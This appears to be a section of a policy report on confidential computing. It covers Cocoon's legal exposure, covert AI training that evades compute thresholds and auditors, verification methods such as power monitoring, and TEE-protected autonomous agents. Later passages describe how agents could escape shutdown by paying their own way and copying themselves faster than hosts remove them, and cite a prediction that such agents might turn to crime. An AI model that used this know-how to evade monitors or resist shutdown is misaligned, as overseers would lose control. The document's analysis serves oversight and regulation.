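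Cocoon is also less decentralised than the description suggests. As of March 2026, the Cocoon team ran all the proxies and managed the list of approved software "for simplicity". A court seeking information about a Telegram user's request could ask several parties.

| Party | What it has | What a court could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | The user's account and, as the client, the request itself | Identity records, perhaps the text |
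| The Cocoon team | The proxies and the list of approved software and models | Traffic records, or a change to the list |
| The worker's owner | The server and a wallet | Traffic records, or the server itself |
| The TON blockchain | Public payment records | No order needed |

Only the Cocoon client can see requests and answers, and for Telegram's own features the client runs on Telegram's servers. A warrant for a translation could therefore go to Telegram, much as it would have before Cocoon existed.

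An offender who writes his own client and pays from an anonymous wallet is a harder case. The workers' owners can't read his requests, and nobody has his name. For now, the team's proxies handle his traffic, and the team can remove a model from the list or block an address. The team plans to let anyone run a proxy and to let the network's participants vote on the list of models. If a court then ordered one participant to vote for a change, the others could outvote him. The software is public, and the address of the controlling contract is a setting that Cocoon's measurements don't cover, so a group that disliked the team's decisions could probably start a copy of the network with its own list.

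Police could join the network by running their own workers. They would have physical access to these machines, and researchers have shown that cheap equipment can defeat the protection on current Intel servers. If police ran 10 of 1,000 equally busy workers, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of sending at least one to a police machine ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The chance would be the same if a blackmailer bought and ran the 10 machines. Police would see the text but not the sender's name, and most of the text would come from people translating messages from their relatives.

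## AI training and autonomous agents on hidden computers

The machines in Cocoon mostly summarise and translate other people's text. Confidential machines with similar chips could also train a new AI model without a regulator's knowledge, or run an AI program that controls its own money and that even its developer can't overrule. Both uses would hide advanced AI, and there may be no victim to complain until the work has finished.

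### Why regulators count computing power

Training a large AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Inspectors can count these chips because they are physical objects from a few manufacturers, whereas the finished model is a file that anyone can copy or send abroad. Gloria Z suggests that chips may be AI's equivalent of the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track, but expects AI to be much harder to control.

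Some rules therefore require registration, reporting or an audit when a training run exceeds a set amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite a US executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a treaty with a "strict threshold" of $10^{24}$ operations.

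Regulators can't easily enforce a computing-power threshold for AI training on hidden compute, where the host, regulators and investigators can't see what the work is. A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides a training run as effectively as it hides patient records. But the same TEE can show what a machine is doing if the machine's owner agrees to run software that an auditor has examined. Gloria Z proposes that this software add a summary of each AI job, including the computing power it used, to a tamper-evident log. The auditor could then check which model ran without reading anyone's conversations.

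### Three tests of a declaration

Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 chips do nothing but answer users' questions with approved models. Each log entry gives the time, the server and the model, with hashes of the input and output. Gloria Z divides the auditor's task into three tests:

- **Accuracy:** the job ran as described, with that model and that amount of computing.
- **Compliance with policy:** the model was an approved one, and the required filters and access controls were on.
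- **Completeness:** the chips did no significant work that is missing from the log.

Attestation can provide much of the evidence needed for the first two tests, if the measurement is complete and nobody has forged the report. It helps little with the third, because it describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server, and the isolation that protects each machine also prevents its attestation from covering the other. Every attestation the auditor receives could be true while the second machine trains a forbidden model. Chips that the company never declared would produce no attestations.

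### One per cent of a data centre

Gloria Z shows how little hidden work would matter. If each of the 10,000 chips performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, 1% of the data centre performs $10^{17}$. The time it needs to reach MIRI's strict threshold is

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

An auditor who had correctly accounted for 99% of the computing would still miss it.

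The assumed speed is roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100, so the hidden work amounts to 100 H100s running at full speed. Real training runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another, so the table also shows the result at 40% of peak speed, a plausible figure for a well-run project. The table's two hourly prices, a transaction index of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53, come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

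| | At peak speed | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Time on 100 chips | 116 days | 289 days |
| Chip-hours | 278,000 | 694,000 |
| Cost at $2.74 an hour | $0.76 million | $1.9 million |
| Cost at $3.53 an hour | $0.98 million | $2.5 million |

Those totals use October prices, and H100 rental prices were rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The totals also leave out staff, training data and failed attempts. A run at the American order's threshold would cost 100 times as much, or at least $190 million.

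### Who would train a model in secret

A criminal business the size of Archetyp, the drug market that police closed in 2025, could probably afford $2 million. But it would also need engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together for months, and a reason to train its own model instead of using an existing one.

It is hard to find a reason for criminals to train their own models, because capable open-weight models are free to download. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) names the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and cites research in which a few hours of extra training removed an open model's safeguards entirely. A fraud gang that trained its own model would be paying millions for one that was probably worse than a free one, and the lone knife attackers in Europol's figures had no use for a model.

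Criminals are much more likely to adapt a downloaded model than to train one from scratch. Adapting a model takes so little computing that no threshold near $10^{24}$ operations would catch it, with or without a TEE. If a gang did attempt a full training run on rented machines, the host might not see the work, but it would know that one customer had rented 250 of its best chips for four months, and could ask why.

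A state or an AI company has a stronger motive to train a model in secret if it has signed an agreement that forbids that model, and it may already have the chips and engineers. If it owns the data centre, it doesn't need a TEE to hide from the host, because it is the host. It could still use confidential computing as an excuse, by telling inspectors, perhaps truthfully, that it cannot see what its tenants are doing. Secret training is therefore mainly a problem for agreements between governments and for the regulation of large companies, and it adds little to the case that confidential computing helps ordinary criminals.

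### Checks from outside the machine

Without reading any memory, inspectors could try to check that a data centre has declared all its computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. To test the register, a verifier reruns some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

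Sampling makes rerunning jobs practical. If a company had falsified 1% of its entries to cover for hidden work, a verifier who reran 300 randomly chosen jobs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). Rerunning declared jobs can't reveal undeclared work, though. Even an honest data centre always has some idle chips, so the company would also have to prove that the chips it reported as idle really were.

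Gloria Z suggests surprise challenges for this purpose. The auditor has a chip run a quick calculation on data that should already be in its memory, and a chip whose memory holds something else can't finish in time. Researchers have tried some verification methods with small models inside processor enclaves, but not yet with the largest models or in working data centres.

Network traffic is another possible source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a system of taps that record random samples of the data going in and out of AI chips. Tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult, because they carry terabytes every second. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and use more open designs, so tapping them looks more feasible but would reveal less.

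Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The processor would oversee the whole chip instead of one virtual machine, as the completeness test requires. It would take years to reach most data centres because it needs new hardware.

### What a power meter can reveal

Researchers have tested power measurements more than the other outside checks. An inspector can clamp a meter to a cable without relying on the operator's chips or software, and the meter doesn't read anyone's data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham express a machine's power draw $P$ as

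$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy each one takes, and $P_0$ everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The inspector wants to know $F$, but the meter gives only $P$. In tests on an Nvidia A100, $r$ varied about twofold even within one number format, depending mainly on the data, and about 25-fold across formats. One reading can therefore fit very different amounts of computing.

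Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much hidden work inspectors could not rule out from a reading. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some number formats faster than the one that defines the capacity. When inspectors had several other advantages, including being able to rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed, it fell to 5.9%. In a data centre of 10,000 chips, that would still allow 590 chips' worth of hidden work, enough to reach $10^{24}$ operations in about 20 days at peak speed.

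These upper limits are cautious because they combine worst-case values that may never occur together. But the calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work actually ran, so a meter can't replace the test for accuracy.

The rhythm of a data centre's power draw is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes the power rise and fall in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this cycle as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of observations. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of the best-hidden runs. In small experiments, hiding a run that well required 93% to 267% more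 computing to produce an equally good model.

Those results don't apply to Gloria Z's 1%. The run that Kimpson and colleagues were looking for accounted for nine-tenths of the simulated workload's peak power. Four smaller training runs, at about 1.25% each, were part of the background, and the program wasn't meant to flag them. The method is therefore suited to detecting a data centre that secretly uses most of its chips for training, and nobody has shown that it could find a run on 100 chips out of 10,000.

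Measuring each chip separately avoids that problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did its declared work. A program flagged anything that looked different from that recording. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, and in a separate day-long test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. The program needs no examples of cheating, so inspectors don't have to guess the method. Kimpson reports that two earlier classifiers, which learned from examples, identified training with 97% to 98% accuracy but caught as little as 43% of it under some unfamiliar disguises.

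The test used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and nobody has tried the method on a working cluster. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to look for alarms on many chips at once, the pattern they would expect from a large training run.

An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so a harmless job that the company forgot to list would set it off too. More seriously, the monitor can miss training if the original recording is corrupt, so inspectors have to supervise the recording and keep testing the monitor with known examples of training.

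### Agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as posting messages or making payments. The person who runs an agent usually has its passwords and can overrule it. Some developers have instead put an agent's passwords and keys in a TEE, where nobody else, including the developers, can use them. A cryptocurrency wallet suits this arrangement because whoever has its private key controls the money, and no bank asks for identification.

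One early example was TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on the social network X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that the agent's creators wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. The agent ran in a confidential virtual machine and had sole control of the account and an Ethereum wallet, and outsiders could compare its published code with the attestation. However, the software released the account's password to an administrator after seven days, the AI model came from an outside service, and the team could unplug the only machine the agent ran on. The experiment showed that an agent can have exclusive use of its keys, but this one still depended on people to keep it running.

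In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied Spore.fun as an experiment in evolution. Each of its agents runs in a TEE on Phala's cloud, issues its own cryptocurrency token to raise money, and can create new agents. The developers designed the server to stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks.

Protecting an agent's keys doesn't make its judgement reliable. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work on such agents. One described how outsiders repeated a false claim on social media until a Spore.fun agent believed it owned somebody else's token. A criminal who entrusted money to an agent would run the same risk, because a rival or an undercover officer could try to persuade the agent to hand it over.

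### Who can stop an agent

*Trustless Autonomy* lists agents of this kind as having no kill switch "by default". But several interviewees said that in practice they could stop an agent by cutting off the services it uses, and one said that most of today's agents would fail without data feeds or access to an AI model. Allen and colleagues note that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because operators can still shut down the servers it runs on. This is also true of agents in a TEE, because the host can pause or end any confidential virtual machine.

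An agent could escape that control only by paying its own way and moving between hosts. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

1. The agent uses tools, but a person pays for everything.
2. It earns at least as much as it costs to run.
3. It starts new copies of itself faster than others can shut them down.
4. It also adapts its own methods and software as conditions change.

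Qu and colleagues know of no agent that has reached the fourth level, but argue that the necessary technology exists. Reaching the second level depends mostly on whether an agent earns enough to cover its running costs. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting a single H100 for that week at $2.74 an hour would cost $460, so the agent would lose money. At $1 an hour, the running cost they quote for one cheap model, the week would cost $168 and the agent would narrowly cover its costs.

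They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agent completed only 2.5% of real freelance projects to a professional standard. But they expect more kinds of work to become profitable for agents as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper, and an agent needs only one narrow trade to cover its costs. Even a profitable agent stops working if it relies on a company's model and the company closes its account.

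The third level is a race between copying and removal. Suppose there are 100 copies of an agent. If new copies add 20% to the total each week while hosts remove 30%, about 35 copies are left after ten weeks. With the rates reversed, there are about 260. A TEE makes removal slower, because a host can't search its machines' memory for the agent. But identical copies have identical measurements, so hosts that required attestation from their tenants could share the measurement of a known criminal agent and refuse to run it, though few hosts now ask for attestation.

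A criminal who wants to profit from an agent has a reason to limit its independence. Qu and colleagues note that if each copy keeps its own earnings, the developer loses both control and income. If the copies share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer a cut, the payments leave a trail for investigators. An extortionist would probably accept that risk to get paid. Someone who only wanted to cause harm could give up control of the agent, which is a more worrying case but also a rarer one.

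An agent might turn to crime without being told to. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that aims only to maximise its income could find that illegal work pays better, and could hire people through websites that already let agents recruit humans for physical tasks. This is still a prediction, and good safety training should make such behaviour less likely.

The hardware that protects an agent can also limit what it does. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service that keeps the keys in a TEE separate from the agent. The TEE signs each payment the agent requests only if it meets fixed rules, such as a spending limit. This protects an honest owner from an agent that makes mistakes or is tricked, but as with other in-enclave safeguards, an owner with criminal aims can leave the rules out.

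### Who is liable

No legal system treats an AI agent as a person that victims can sue or prosecutors can charge, so courts look to the people behind it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to go ahead after a teenager's suicide. One developer in the interview study took the same view of an agent whose token somebody else had launched: "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible".

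That reasoning works while somebody can still switch the agent off. If the developer has given up control, the others who might be held responsible are the hosts that run the agent and the investors who hold its tokens. Each has a plausible defence. A host in the EU, for example, could probably rely on the same immunity it has when its tenant is human, at least until it received a valid complaint.

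Some lawyers and technologists would give agents a limited legal status, a little like a company's, so that courts could fine them or make them carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that developers could use this status to shift blame to the agent for harm they had planned. They would prefer to let courts seize an agent's money and also hold liable the people who enable or profit from it. Seizure would be difficult if the only key to the agent's wallet were inside a TEE. A court could order an exchange to block the money when the agent tried to convert it, but the people who launched the agent or profit from it would usually be easier to reach.
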